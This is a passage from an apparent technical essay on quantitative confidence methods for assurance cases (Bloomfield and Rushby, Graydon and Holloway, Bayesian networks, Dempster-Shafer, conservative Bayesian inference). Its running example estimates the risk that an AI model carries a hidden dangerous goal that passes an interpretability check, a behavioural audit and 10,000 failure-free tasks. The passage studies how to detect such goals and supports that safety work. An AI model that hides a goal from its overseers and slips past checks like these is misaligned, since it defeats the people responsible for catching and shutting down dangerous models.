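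The conditional chain is also useful if the developer uses the check as a monitor. Suppose the monitor detects 54% of hazards, reviewers confirm 90% of the correct alarms, and the company shuts the model down in 95% of confirmed cases. The process then stops 46% of hazards.

### Where to record a known gap

A developer who knows that a check is incomplete can record this in three places, and the choice affects the result.

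- An uncovered partition. The invisible forms get a group of their own with a weight of 40%. If no other evidence deals with them, confidence in that group is zero and the total is 54%. If the developer later adds an audit, its contribution goes into the same group.
- A sideclaim about completeness. The step from the clean scan to the absence of a hidden goal is valid only if the scan could have detected the goal. Confidence in the sideclaim then multiplies everything below it.
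- A residual doubt. The developer states the gap openly, argues that its risk is negligible, and either leaves it out of the calculation or gives a probability that it will make no difference.

Bloomfield and Rushby favour the sideclaim. They note that another method, by Cyra and Górski, allows a gap in an argument that no subclaim covers, and say that they would absorb such a gap into the sideclaim. (Hobbs and Lloyd's method, which *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) describes, uses a "leakage" figure, the probability that the parent claim is false even if every subclaim is true.)

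The credit for the check depends on how the sideclaim is worded. If it states that any hidden goal in this model would have a form the check can detect, the developer's confidence in it is 60%, and 60% × 90% again gives 54%. If it states that the check can detect every form a hidden goal might take, the developer already knows it is false, so both the confidence in it and the credit for the check are zero. A sideclaim therefore works well for a suspected gap, but a known gap should be handled with a partition.

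A sideclaim can also waste other evidence. If the developer puts both tests under the 60% sideclaim, the tests together eliminate 97% of the visible concerns, and multiplying by 60% reduces this to 58%. The result leaves out the audit's ability to find invisible forms, which was the main reason for running it.

The same problem arises with sideclaims about independence. In the testing example, Bloomfield and Rushby suppose 90% confidence that testing and static analysis are sufficiently diverse, which lowers the result from 99.5% to 89.5%. They conclude that diversity adds little when the sideclaim is doubtful. But 89.5% is less than the 95% from testing alone, even though testing would still eliminate 95% of concerns if the two methods overlapped. Weighting the two possibilities gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

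Bloomfield and Rushby's conclusion includes a formula that averages the risk if the assurance argument is correct with the risk if it isn't, weighted by confidence in the argument. If a developer is only 50% sure of the sideclaim that the two checks miss hazards independently, multiplying 86% by that confidence gives 43%. Averaging 86% with the 70% from containment gives 78%, which is much more reasonable.

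Treating a large blind spot as a residual doubt is the least suitable way to handle it. To accept a residual doubt, the developer must show that its risk, meaning the likelihood that it was wrongly dismissed combined with its worst consequences, is below a threshold. Bloomfield and Rushby call a doubt significant if its risk exceeds the threshold by itself, and the developer must then eliminate or mitigate it. Minor doubts are acceptable individually but not in large numbers. In their example, ten static analyser warnings that need human review might be acceptable, but a hundred would not. A class of minor doubts is manageable if its combined risk stays below the threshold, and negligible doubts don't matter even in large numbers.

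In the running example, the blind spot leaves a 2% chance (40% of 5%) of a dangerous model that this check could never flag. Few people would call that negligible. The term "residual doubt" would better suit a much smaller gap, such as a few prompts that the tool failed to process.

### Soundness before scoring

Bloomfield and Rushby require an argument to pass a logical assessment before anyone calculates confidence in it. Each parent claim must follow deductively from its subclaims and sideclaim. If the subclaims only suggest the parent claim, they consider the step either fallacious or missing a subclaim. Reviewers also look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step. The developer must refute each defeater, change the argument or accept the defeater as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby want the result to be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would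 change the decision.

Suppose the developer claims that the model has no hidden dangerous goal because the interpretability check found none. A reviewer objects that the check can't detect goals of certain forms. The developer can't refute this because it is true, and the gap is too large to accept as a residual doubt. The claim is therefore unsupported and gets no confidence value, not even a low one.

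The developer could narrow the claim to hidden goals that would leave a readable trace on the prompts tested, or add evidence about goals that would not. The developer could also put the uncertainty into the claim, for example by claiming that the probability of a hidden goal is at most 3%. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this when a decision needs an explicit probability. The argument would then include the use of Bayes' rule to reduce doubt from 5% to 2.4%, and reviewers could challenge the coverage estimate as a subclaim.

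The rule is more relaxed during development. In their 2020 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest marking an incomplete step with an unsupported sideclaim that amounts to "something missing here". The marker lets work continue and shows that the step isn't finished.

Taken strictly, the rule also disqualifies the running example. An assessor who thinks a check eliminates 54% of concerns, or even 70%, would hardly accept that it rules out the hazard. The percentages show how the formulas behave, but Bloomfield and Rushby would ask for better evidence before calculating any of them. Under the rule, a check with a known gap therefore can't support a broad claim, though it can fully support a narrow one. This guards well against exaggeration but doesn't help a developer choose between two imperfect sets of evidence.

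### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway tested earlier confidence methods by reproducing published examples and then changing the inputs. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve methods. For the other three, they had no example they could reproduce or adapt.

Graydon and Holloway's most important finding is that good evidence about some hazards can mask a lack of evidence about another. One case has 21 hazards and uses a method by Ayoub and colleagues that averages over them. With good evidence for every hazard, the top claim scores 0.801. They then suppose that someone entered the wrong premises into a theorem prover, so that the proof about one hazard doesn't show what it should. The score falls only to 0.765, and the argument still passes.

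Bloomfield and Rushby admit that most methods, including their own, are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. They reply that nobody would judge the undermined subclaim true, so the assessment would stop before the calculation. This reply covers only extremely weak subclaims. If twenty subclaims have 99% confidence and one that the assessors have accepted as true has 80%, the average is still 98%. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the numbers to draw attention to such a subclaim, which will happen if someone reads the figure for every claim and not just the top-level one.

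Graydon and Holloway also found that the score can depend on how an analyst happens to divide up the hazards. If the 21-hazard example treats 19 of the well-supported hazards as one, nothing about the system or its evidence changes, but the score drops sharply. (They print 0.079, apparently because they still divided by 21 when only three hazards remained. Dividing by three gives 0.56, which is still a large drop.)

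Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a simpler version. Two subclaims with confidences of 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the first into ten subclaims at 95% raises the average to 90.9%. They call this contrived, because arguments usually divide naturally and because splitting a test campaign into ten would lower confidence in each part. A better answer is to weight each subclaim by the share of the concerns it covers. If the original subclaim covered half of the concerns, each of its ten parts covers a twentieth, and the weighted average is still 72.5%. The error comes from giving equal weights to subclaims that cover unequal shares of the concerns. Graydon and Holloway observe that every published example with weights for hazards weighted them equally.

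This matters for interpretability because a developer can list almost any number of kinds of hidden goal that a check can detect. If the check finds each of nine kinds 90% of the time and can't detect one further group at all, the unweighted average is 81%. If that group accounts for 40% of the concerns, the correct figure is 54%.

A second group of counterexamples concerns multiplication. In Cyra and Górski's method, an assessor who has high confidence or better that each of twenty hazards is under control ends up with very low confidence in the system. The result is the same when nineteen hazards are certainly under control and the twentieth has almost no supporting evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby agree with this criticism and give it as a reason for abandoning their own product formula, except where the subclaims form a chain.

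The last counterexample is about completeness, so it is closest to the problem of an incomplete check. Zhao and colleagues calculated 89.5% confidence that a system was safe, given 85% confidence that the list of hazards was complete. Graydon and Holloway changed the 85% to 99.9% and then to 0.1%, and the result only moved to 90.0% and 86.4%, so somebody with almost no confidence in the hazard list would still be 86% confident in the system. With Bloomfield and Rushby's sideclaim, the results for 85%, 99.9% and 0.1% are 76.5%, 89.9% and 0.09%. (Their reply gives the last as 0.009% because it misquotes the 0.1% as 0.01%.) Bloomfield and Rushby add that an argument with such a sideclaim would fail the logical assessment anyway.

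These replies show that the method avoids some known errors, but they don't show that its numbers are accurate. Graydon and Holloway asked for evidence on whether different assessors get similar results from the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments about one system get similar scores, and whether high scores go with fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby report no studies of these questions for their method. They acknowledge that participants in surveys and experiments have shown little enthusiasm for quantitative methods, and hope that simpler calculations alongside the logical review will change this.

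### Product of doubts and Bayes' rule

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the posterior probability of a claim at the bottom of an argument as the confidence in it. If two such confidences are combined by product of doubts, the result can be far too high compared with Bayes' rule, because both posteriors already include the prior. Their paper doesn't make this comparison.

Suppose that one result by itself would leave an assessor 95% confident in a claim, and another by itself would leave the same assessor 90% confident. Suppose also that the results are independent, both when the claim is true and when it is false. Bayes' rule then gives:

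odds after both = (odds after the first × odds after the second) / prior odds

From an even prior, the odds are 19 × 9 / 1, or 171 to 1, which is 99.4% confidence. From a prior of 90%, the odds are 19 × 9 / 9, or 19 to 1, which is 95%. The second result adds nothing in this case because it left the assessor's confidence unchanged at 90%.

| Prior confidence | Bayes' rule | Product of doubts |
|---|---|---|
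| 10% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| 80% | 97.7% | 99.5% |
| 90% | 95.0% | 99.5% |

The developer, whose prior is 95%, has the same problem. A clean interpretability check alone leaves 2.4% doubt, and a clean audit alone leaves 1.6%. Multiplying these gives 0.04%, while Bayes' rule gives 0.7%, almost twenty times as much. Multiplying counts the developer's prior twice, once with each test.

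The best defence of the formula is that it should combine shares of concerns eliminated rather than posteriors. The two tests together leave 13.8% of the concerns. Multiplying the initial 5% doubt by 13.8% gives 0.69%, close to the 0.72% from Bayes' rule. On this reading, product of doubts soundly combines independent evidence, and the assessor brings in the prior once, at the end. Bloomfield and Rushby's diagrams, which show areas of concern that each subclaim removes, fit this reading better than their advice about posteriors does.

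Their procedure offers some protection even if an assessor uses posteriors. They advise weighing each item of evidence first, and an assessor who does so would give the result that left confidence at 90% a weight of zero and discard it. In this example, the formula is also slightly cautious for anyone who starts below about 46% confidence, and assurance cases are supposed to start from the assumption that the system is unsafe. But the developer's clean scan has a weight of 0.34 bans, and an assessor who accepts it and starts from 95% confidence will still get the wrong answer by multiplying posteriors.

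## Shared assumptions, Bayesian networks and belief functions

Overlooking an assumption that two tests share, like counting a prior twice, can overstate what the tests show together. For example, the developer may have validated the interpretability check and the behavioural audit on the same model organisms. If real hidden goals look nothing like the ones in those organisms, both tests are weaker than reported, and the developer has no reason to notice.

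### Multi-legged arguments

Safety engineers call an argument multi-legged if it has several separate lines of support for the same claim. The safety case for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, used two legs to argue that its protection software was reliable. Engineers had used such arguments for years without a theory of how much confidence the extra leg added. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) made a tentative start on such a theory.

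In their account, each leg consists of a claim, some evidence and the assumptions that connect them. The evidence in a testing leg might be 4,603 demands without a failure, which gives 99% confidence that the pfd is below one in 1,000, assuming that the tests represent real use. The evidence in a proof leg might be a mathematical proof that the program implements its formal specification, which makes it certain that the program has no faults, assuming that the specification captures what the engineers wanted.

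Let *a* be the doubt that remains if a leg's assumptions are true, and *p* the probability that they are false. If the assessor cautiously treats the claim as false whenever the assumptions are false, then:

doubt from one leg ≤ *p* + (1 − *p*)*a*

If *a* and *p* are both 1%, doubt is about 2%, twice what it would be without the doubt about the assumptions. More testing reduces *a*, but doubt can't fall below *p*. Coverage limits an interpretability check in much the same way.

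A second leg helps because its assumptions may be true when those of the first leg are false. Let *r* be the probability that both sets of assumptions are false. If two sound legs count for no more than one, which is again cautious, then:

doubt from two legs ≤ *r* + (1 − *r*)*a*

Bloomfield and Littlewood set *a* and *p* to 10%, so that one leg gives 81% confidence.

| Probability that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence from two legs |
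|---|---|
| 10% (they always fail together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% (as if independent) | 89.1% |
| 0.5% | 89.55% |
| 0% | 90% |

Combining a testing leg with a proof leg works better, because a sound proof leaves no doubt. If the two legs' assumptions are independent, confidence rises to 98.1%, compared with 81% for testing alone and 90% for the proof alone. If the assumptions always fail together, confidence is only 90%, the same as for the proof alone.

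Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that assumptions are usually independent. If engineers find that their tests didn't represent real use, they have probably misunderstood the system in other ways too, and may have written the wrong specification. Bloomfield and Littlewood also cite a study of physicists' estimates of constants such as the speed of light. For more than a century, physicists were overconfident about the accuracy of these estimates, even though rival groups were checking each other's work.

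### Littlewood and Wright's network

A Bayesian belief network keeps more detail than the inequalities above, which reduce each leg to a couple of numbers. It is a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second node's probabilities depend on the first. The assessor fills in a table of probabilities for every node, and can then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of any node once some of the others are known.

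In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) built a network for a testing leg and a verification leg.

| Node | Depends on |
|---|---|
| Is the specification correct? | nothing |
| What is the system's true pfd? | specification |
| Is the test oracle correct? | specification |
| Did testing reveal any failures? | pfd, oracle |
| Did the system pass verification? | pfd, specification |
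| Do the assessors accept the claim? | testing, verification |

The specification is the shared assumption, since a mistake in it can undermine both the oracle and the verification. As a worst case, Littlewood and Wright assumed that an incorrect oracle never reports a failure and that any system passes verification against an incorrect specification. They derived an algebraic formula for the doubt that the probability of failure on demand is below one in 1,000, after 4,602 tests without a failure and a successful verification. The formula let them vary the assessor's trust in the specification and oracle, the association between the two, and the number of tests.

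In one example, the specification and the oracle each had an 80% chance of being correct, and there was a 10% chance that both were wrong (independence would give 4%). Doubt was 12% with verification alone, 7.4% with testing alone and 6.2% with both, so adding verification to testing reduced doubt by only 1.2 percentage points.

Littlewood and Wright's best-known example is more encouraging, because each leg alone left 12% doubt and the two together left 4.5%. They describe the association between the assumptions in this example as positive, but the probabilities they print make it negative. The specification and oracle are both wrong 10% of the time, whereas independence would give 17.5%. With a positive association of the same size, their formula gives a doubt of about 9%. The large gain therefore depends on the assumptions failing together less often than they would if independent, which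 few assessors could defend.

They also found cases in which good news lowered confidence. In one, an assessor's confidence in the claim fell from 99.6% to 66.8% after 17,921 tests without a failure. The assessor had expected a pfd of about 0.0004, which satisfies the claim but should have produced about seven failures in that many tests. The absence of failures therefore suggested that the oracle was faulty, and the probability of this rose from 0.6% to 47%. That cast doubt on the specification, and therefore on the system.

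In another case, each leg was good news by itself, but adding verification to testing made things worse:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Verification only | 96.6% |
| Testing only | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

The assessor thought that very few systems were perfect and that an imperfect system would almost never pass verification against a correct specification. The assessor therefore took a pass as a sign that the specification might be wrong. Littlewood and Wright admit that some of the beliefs behind these cases look unrealistic, and they take no position on whether real experts would hold them.

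This kind of reversal can't happen if neither test raises false alarms. A harmless model then always passes, so confidence after any set of clean results is 95% divided by the probability of those results, which is at least 95%. Littlewood and Wright use the same proof for failure-free testing when the claim is that a system is perfect. If the tests can raise false alarms, this result is no longer guaranteed. For example, if 5% of harmless models raise an alarm and 97% of dangerous ones pass, a clean result slightly increases the probability of danger. The guarantee also fails if the claim allows a small rate of harmful acts, as the claim about the pfd does.

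Littlewood and Wright's main advice is to treat these networks with "great respect and humility", because software will calculate an answer whether or not anyone understands it. Bloomfield and Rushby accidentally provide an example in their small network for software testing, where an incorrect system passes 5% of the time if the oracle is correct and 30% of the time if it isn't. Their software gives 33% overall, which can't be right, because an average can't be higher than both the figures it averages.

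### A network for the developer's two checks

The developer's network needs only four nodes: whether the model has a hidden goal, whether the model organisms used for validation resemble models with real hidden goals, and the results of the two tests. Each result depends on both of the first two nodes. Nobody can observe whether the organisms are realistic, so the assessor has to assign a probability that they are, say 50%.

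Suppose that the interpretability check has 90% coverage if the organisms are realistic and 30% if they aren't. With 90% sensitivity, it misses 19% of hidden goals in the first case and 73% in the second. Suppose also that the audit misses 10% and 50%, respectively. The average miss rates are 46% for the check and 30% for the audit, as in the original example.

| Are the organisms realistic? | Check misses | Audit misses | Both miss |
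|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (50%) | 19% | 10% | 1.9% |
| No (50%) | 73% | 50% | 36.5% |
| Average | 46% | 30% | 19.2% |

The figures in the last column assume that the two tests miss independently once the assessor knows whether the organisms are realistic. Their average, 19.2%, is higher than the 13.8% from multiplying 46% by 30%. The calculation is easiest to follow with 200,000 models:

1. At the 5% prior, 10,000 models have a hidden goal and 190,000 are harmless.
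2. The organisms are realistic for 5,000 of the dangerous models. The check misses 950 of these, and the audit misses 95 of the 950.
3. The organisms are unrealistic for the other 5,000. The check misses 3,650 of these, and the audit misses 1,825 of the 3,650.
4. In total, 95 + 1,825 = 1,920 dangerous models pass both tests, along with all 190,000 harmless ones.
5. Doubt after two clean results is 1,920 / 191,920, or 1.0%.

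Without the hidden node, 13.8% of the dangerous models, or 1,380, pass both tests, and doubt is 0.7%, as before. The shared assumption increases doubt by almost 40%, although neither test's average miss rate changes.

The increase occurs because a clean first result makes it more likely that the organisms are unrealistic. Of the 4,600 dangerous models that pass the check, 3,650 are cases where the organisms are unrealistic, and the audit is weak in those cases too. Its miss rate on these 4,600 models is therefore 42%, not 30%.

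A developer who never asked whether the organisms were realistic would do much worse. Tests on those organisms would suggest miss rates of 19% and 10%, so the developer would report a doubt of 0.1%, a tenth of the correct figure.

The network also helps the developer decide what to work on next. Raising the check's sensitivity from 90% to 100% would reduce doubt only from 1.0% to 0.94%. Evidence that raised the probability that the organisms are realistic from 50% to 80% would reduce doubt to 0.46%. New evidence could also lower that probability, and if the developer learned that the organisms were unrealistic, doubt would rise to 1.9%.

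Another arrow, linking the organisms' realism to the presence of a hidden goal, could also matter. Perhaps a developer who understands hidden goals poorly is more likely both to build unrealistic organisms and to produce a model with a hidden goal. Suppose the prior is 2% if the organisms are realistic and 8% if they aren't, which still averages 5%. The probability of a hidden goal after two clean results is then 1.5%, because most models with hidden goals are now cases where both tests are weak.

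Bloomfield and Rushby recommend networks only for steps of an argument where the subclaims have complicated dependencies. They warn that nobody can generate a useful network automatically from the argument, because the dependencies aren't recorded in it. In the developer's case, the argument might omit the fact that both tests were validated on the same organisms. Someone has to think of adding a node for this, because nothing in the network shows that it is missing.

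### Belief functions and the uncovered 40%

In Bayesian reasoning, the assessor has to divide all belief between "hidden goal" and "no hidden goal". Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster developed in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer extended in the 1970s, lets the assessor leave some belief uncommitted. Barrett and colleagues see this as a possible advantage for AI safety cases, because it separates uncertainty about a claim from belief that the claim is false.

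Shafer's *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* uses a partially reliable witness as a basic example. If a witness is reliable with probability *p*, the testimony justifies a belief of *p* in what the witness reports. The remaining 1 − *p* stays uncommitted, because an unreliable witness may still happen to be right. Shafer's *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (2016) traces this reasoning to George Hooper, a seventeenth-century bishop. When two independent witnesses agree, the belief that remains uncommitted is the product of their individual uncommitted beliefs.

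The developer's clean scan can be treated as testimony of this kind. Since the check would report 54% of hidden goals, the assessor divides belief into three portions, called masses:

- 0.54 for "no hidden goal"
- 0 for "hidden goal"
- 0.46 uncommitted, of which 0.40 is for forms outside the coverage and 0.06 for misses inside it

The belief in a claim is the total mass that supports it, and its plausibility is one minus the belief in its opposite. After the clean scan, the belief that the model has a hidden goal is 0, because a clean scan isn't evidence for one. The plausibility is still 46%, because the belief that the model has no hidden goal is only 54%.

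The clean audit gives 0.70 to "no hidden goal" and leaves 0.30 uncommitted. Dempster's rule multiplies every mass from one source by every mass from the other, and assigns each product to whatever is compatible with both:

| | Audit: no hidden goal (0.70) | Audit: uncommitted (0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| Scan: no hidden goal (0.54) | 0.378 to no hidden goal | 0.162 to no hidden goal |
| Scan: uncommitted (0.46) | 0.322 to no hidden goal | 0.138 uncommitted |

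The belief that the model has no hidden goal is 0.378 + 0.162 + 0.322, or 86.2%, and 13.8% stays uncommitted. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) uses an equivalent formula, *p* + *q* − *pq*, when two pieces of evidence independently support one claim. This calculation is also the same arithmetic as the product of doubts.

Bayes' rule gave the developer a doubt of 0.7%, while the belief functions allow anything from 0% to 13.8%. The difference comes from the prior, which the belief functions haven't used yet. The assessor can add it as a third source, with 0.95 for "no hidden goal", 0.05 for "hidden goal" and nothing uncommitted. Some of the products now contradict each other, because one source supports a hidden goal and the other rules it out. These add up to 0.05 × 0.862, or 0.0431. Dempster's rule discards them and divides what is left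 by 1 − 0.0431:

belief in a hidden goal = (0.05 × 0.138) / 0.9569 = 0.7%

This matches the Bayesian answer, so belief functions give the check the same weight as Bayes' rule does when the assessor has a full prior. The two methods differ when the assessor doesn't trust the 5% prior. Suppose the assessor will commit only 0.80 to "no hidden goal" and 0.02 to "hidden goal", and leaves 0.18 uncommitted. After both clean results, the belief in a hidden goal is 0.3% and its plausibility is 2.8%. That range represents what this assessor knows more accurately than a single figure would.

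The top of the resulting range, 2.8%, understates the worst case. The assessor's starting position allows the probability of a hidden goal to be anywhere from 2% to 20%, and someone who started at 20% and used Bayes' rule would end at 3.3%. A reader who takes 2.8% as an upper limit on the risk will therefore be slightly too confident.

### Conflict, dependence and rival rules

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule is an example by Lotfi Zadeh. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has a brain tumour and gives meningitis a 1% chance. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives meningitis a 1% chance. Meningitis is the only diagnosis both consider possible, so the rule discards 99.99% of the combined mass and assigns meningitis a belief of 100%.

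*Zadeh Example*, a page of documentation for a statistics package, recounts Rolf Haenni's 2005 argument that the strange result came more from the way the example models the doctors than from the rule. Each doctor's stated beliefs leave no room for that doctor to be wrong. If 10% of each doctor's belief is left uncommitted, the same rule gives about 47% each to tumour and concussion and only 1% to meningitis. That seems a good answer, but it makes the rule safe only if assessors remember to allow for unreliable sources. Two clean results can't conflict, so the objection to the rule matters less for the developer until one test raises an alarm that the other doesn't.

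Dependence is a more serious problem here. Dempster's rule requires independent sources, and according to *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources*, Dempster emphasised how vague this requirement is in practice. If the developer ran the same scan twice and combined the results as if they were independent, belief would rise from 54% to 79%, even if the second run could only repeat the first. Multiplying the miss rates of repeated runs is the same mistake.

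Shafer's answer is to describe the possibilities in enough detail to separate the uncertainties. Suppose a detective has evidence that a burglar was an insider and other evidence that the burglar was tall. If an insider could have used a stool to reach something high up, the two pieces of evidence are connected, and the detective has to include the stool among the possibilities. The developer can likewise include whether the organisms are realistic. Combining the two tests separately in each case leaves 1.9% of belief uncommitted in one and 36.5% in the other. The average is 19.2%, so belief that the model has no hidden goal falls from 86.2% to 80.8%. This works, but as with the Bayesian network, the assessor still has to identify the shared assumption.

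Researchers have also proposed many alternatives to Dempster's rule, and Bloomfield and Rushby take their number as a sign that nobody has settled how to apply the theory. One defence of the variety is that different rules suit different situations. Many of the rules differ only in how they treat conflicting evidence, so they give the same answer for the developer's two clean results. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes subjective logic, a related method that records belief, disbelief and uncertainty as an "opinion".

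The combination rules can disagree sharply once the prior is included. A rule by Ronald Yager, which Cyra and Górski adapted for assurance arguments, makes conflicting mass uncommitted instead of discarding it. With the full 5% prior, it would move the 0.0431 of conflict into the uncommitted portion. Belief in a hidden goal would be 0.7%, but the two clean results would leave its plausibility at the original 5%, whereas Dempster's rule would lower it to 0.7%. An assessor who uses belief functions has to justify the choice of rule as well as the masses.

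Bloomfield and Rushby reject the theory for their own method on broader grounds. They accept that it might help judge individual items of evidence, but think it represents the logical steps of an argument badly, because using it means assessing soundness, objections and strength all at once.

Dempster-Shafer methods may also take more work than Bayesian networks. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* estimates that applying one Dempster-Shafer method to an argument with about 350 nodes would take 26 hours, compared with 14 hours for a method based on Bayesian networks. These figures come from assumed times of five minutes per judgement about evidence and 30 seconds per judgement about a reasoning step, rather than from timing real assessors. The Dempster-Shafer method takes longer mainly because assessors must make two judgements about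 each item of evidence, while the Bayesian method requires only a single probability. Neither estimate includes the time needed to find assumptions missing from the argument.

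## Conservative Bayesian inference and the worst case consistent with stated beliefs

Bayesian networks and belief functions both require numbers that assessors may struggle to defend. These numbers are harder to defend when the evidence is a long run of use without failure, because Bayes' rule then requires a prior distribution over all possible failure rates between 0 and 1. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, observe that people judge probabilities well when they predict often and soon learn the outcome, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Experts in safety-critical software have direct experience of comparatively few products, and seldom have enough information to judge the true failure rates of the reliable ones.

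Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires much less of assessors, who state only the one or two beliefs they can defend. An analyst then finds which of the prior distributions consistent with those beliefs gives the worst result after updating on the evidence.

### One belief about the failure rate

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from informal reasoning used in licensing the Sizewell B nuclear plant. The plant's protection software originally needed a probability of failure on demand no worse than one in 10,000, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the wider safety case found that one in 1,000 would be enough. At one stage people seemed to argue that because they were reasonably confident of one in 10,000, one in 1,000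 was cautious enough to treat as simply true.

To test this argument, suppose an assessor has confidence 1 − *x* that the pfd is at most *y*, and will say nothing more. The chance of failure on a random demand is the average of the assessor's distribution for the pfd. The worst distribution moves every bit of belief as far towards 1 as the statement allows, which puts 1 − *x* exactly at *y* and the remaining *x* at a pfd of 1. The average is then:

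*y*(1 − *x*) + 1 × *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*

The doubt *x* and the claim *y* are interchangeable in this formula, but the doubt is usually far larger. An assessor who is 99% confident that the pfd is below 0.0005 has to accept a failure probability of up to 0.010495, about 21 times the claim. The Sizewell argument works only for someone who is 99.91% confident that the pfd is below one in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues call this result disappointing and don't expect anyone to use it alone.

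Testing changes the worst case quickly, because a system that always fails would fail on the first demand. Bishop and colleagues prove that after *n* failure-free demands the worst prior still has only two points. One stays at *y*, and the other moves down to a failure rate low enough that the system could plausibly have survived the tests. In their example, 50 failure-free demands reduce the bound from 0.010495 to 0.000573. The second point is now at about 2%, and a system with that failure rate has a 36% chance of handling 50 demands without failing.

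When doubt is small, a simple approximation reproduces these figures:

bound ≈ *y* + 0.37 × [*x* / (1 − *x*)] / *n*

Testing shrinks the second term, which is the odds of the doubt, but not the first, so no amount of failure-free operation can take the bound below *y*. Bishop and colleagues think most experts would find this too pessimistic after a very long run of successes. The assessor could state a second belief about a much smaller pfd, but people are very poor at judging the extreme tails of distributions. The assessor could also state a probability that the system has no faults at all. Bishop and colleagues expect experts to be more comfortable with this, because a simple design and a formal proof are direct reasons to think that the engineers got everything right.

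### Fault-freeness combined with failure-free operation

Strigini and Povyakalo developed the second option. They count a defect as a fault only if it would make the system violate its safety requirements in the use that matters, so a fault-free system may still have harmless bugs. If the system is fault-free with probability *P*, its chance of operating without such a violation for any period, however long, is at least *P*.

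That alone would rarely satisfy a regulator. Strigini and Povyakalo imagine being 90% confident that an aircraft's software has no fault that could cause a catastrophe. If the other 10% could mean a 1% chance of catastrophe per flight, most people would want evidence that even faulty software would fail rarely, which operation without failure provides.

The derivation of the worst prior has two steps. The assessor has placed *P* on a pfd of zero and has said nothing about how the remaining 1 − *P* is spread over other values. Strigini and Povyakalo first prove that gathering this remainder at a single well-chosen rate *q* is at least as pessimistic as any way of spreading it out. The chance of failure on the next demand, after *n* successes, is then:

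(1 − *P*) *q* (1 − *q*)ⁿ / [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ]

The second step is to find the worst *q*, which lies between 0 and 1. If *q* is close to 1, a faulty system would almost certainly have failed already, so survival nearly proves that the system is fault-free. If *q* is close to 0, a faulty system does almost no harm. When *P* is high, the denominator barely changes with *q*, so the expression peaks close to where *q*(1 − *q*)ⁿ does, at *q* = 1/(*n* + 1). The worst case is therefore a system that fails about once in every *n* demands, where *n* is the number the assessor has seen.

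A prior that looks pessimistic at first can turn out to be very optimistic. In Strigini and Povyakalo's example, an assessor treats every non-zero probability of failure on demand as equally likely, and so expects a faulty system to fail half the time. Such a system would almost never survive a long test, so a few successes make the assessor nearly certain that the system has no faults.

### The developer's 10,000 tasks

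Suppose the developer in the running example has the model carry out 10,000 tasks, and reviewers find no harmful act. A failure here means a harmful act that serves a hidden goal, so a model without a hidden goal can't fail and counts as fault-free, whatever ordinary mistakes it makes. *P* is therefore the developer's 95% prior belief that there is no hidden goal.

1. Out of 1,000 such models, 950 have no hidden goal and 50 do.
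2. In the worst case, each of the 50 commits a harmful act on about one task in 10,000. The chance of getting through 10,000 tasks without one is 0.9999^10,000, or 37%, so about 18 of the 50 do.
3. Of the 968 models that remain, 1.9% have a hidden goal. Multiplying by one in 10,000 gives 1.9 harmful acts per million tasks.

A clean interpretability check raises *P* to 97.6% by Bayes' rule. Of the 50 dangerous models, 23 pass the check, and 8 or 9 of those also get through the tasks. The bound falls to about 0.9 per million. The check affects the bound only through *P*. It divides the odds that the model has the hazard by 2.17 and the bound by 2.15, because the bound is almost proportional to those odds.

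The bound is also inversely proportional to the number of tasks. Without the check, the developer would need about 21,500 failure-free tasks to reach 0.9 per million, so the clean result replaces 11,500 tasks. Running that many may take an afternoon for a chatbot, but for an agent whose tasks take days and need expert review, the check seems to require much less effort than the extra tasks.

Using the worst case changes the answer far more than the check does. If the developer had treated all non-zero rates as equally likely, the answer before the check would have been about one harmful act in two billion tasks, roughly 3,600 times lower. The evidence would not have justified that difference.

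CBI also avoids one problem with multiplying failure rates. The hidden goals that the check misses might be the ones that lead to harmful acts least often, and so are most likely to get through the tasks without causing one. This can't push the bound above 0.9 per million, because the calculation already assumes the worst rate for every missed goal. The bound still depends on the overall miss rate of 46% being right.

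### How the worst case depends on the question

The worst prior for one question is usually not the worst for another. Bishop and colleagues therefore warn against taking a bound for the next demand and compounding it over a system's lifetime. The analyst has to find a new worst prior for each period of use.

| Chance of a harmful act, after 10,000 failure-free tasks | Before the check | After a clean check |
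|---|---|---|
| On the next task | 1.9 in a million | 0.9 in a million |
| At least once in the next 10,000 tasks | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| At least once in the next million tasks | 4.7% | 2.2% |
| Ever | 5% | 2.4% |

For the next million tasks, the worst-case rate of harm is about one in 200,000 tasks. A model with that rate would probably pass the tests but almost certainly do harm during the next million tasks. As the period grows, the bound returns to the doubt the assessor had before any tasks were run, which only the check has reduced.

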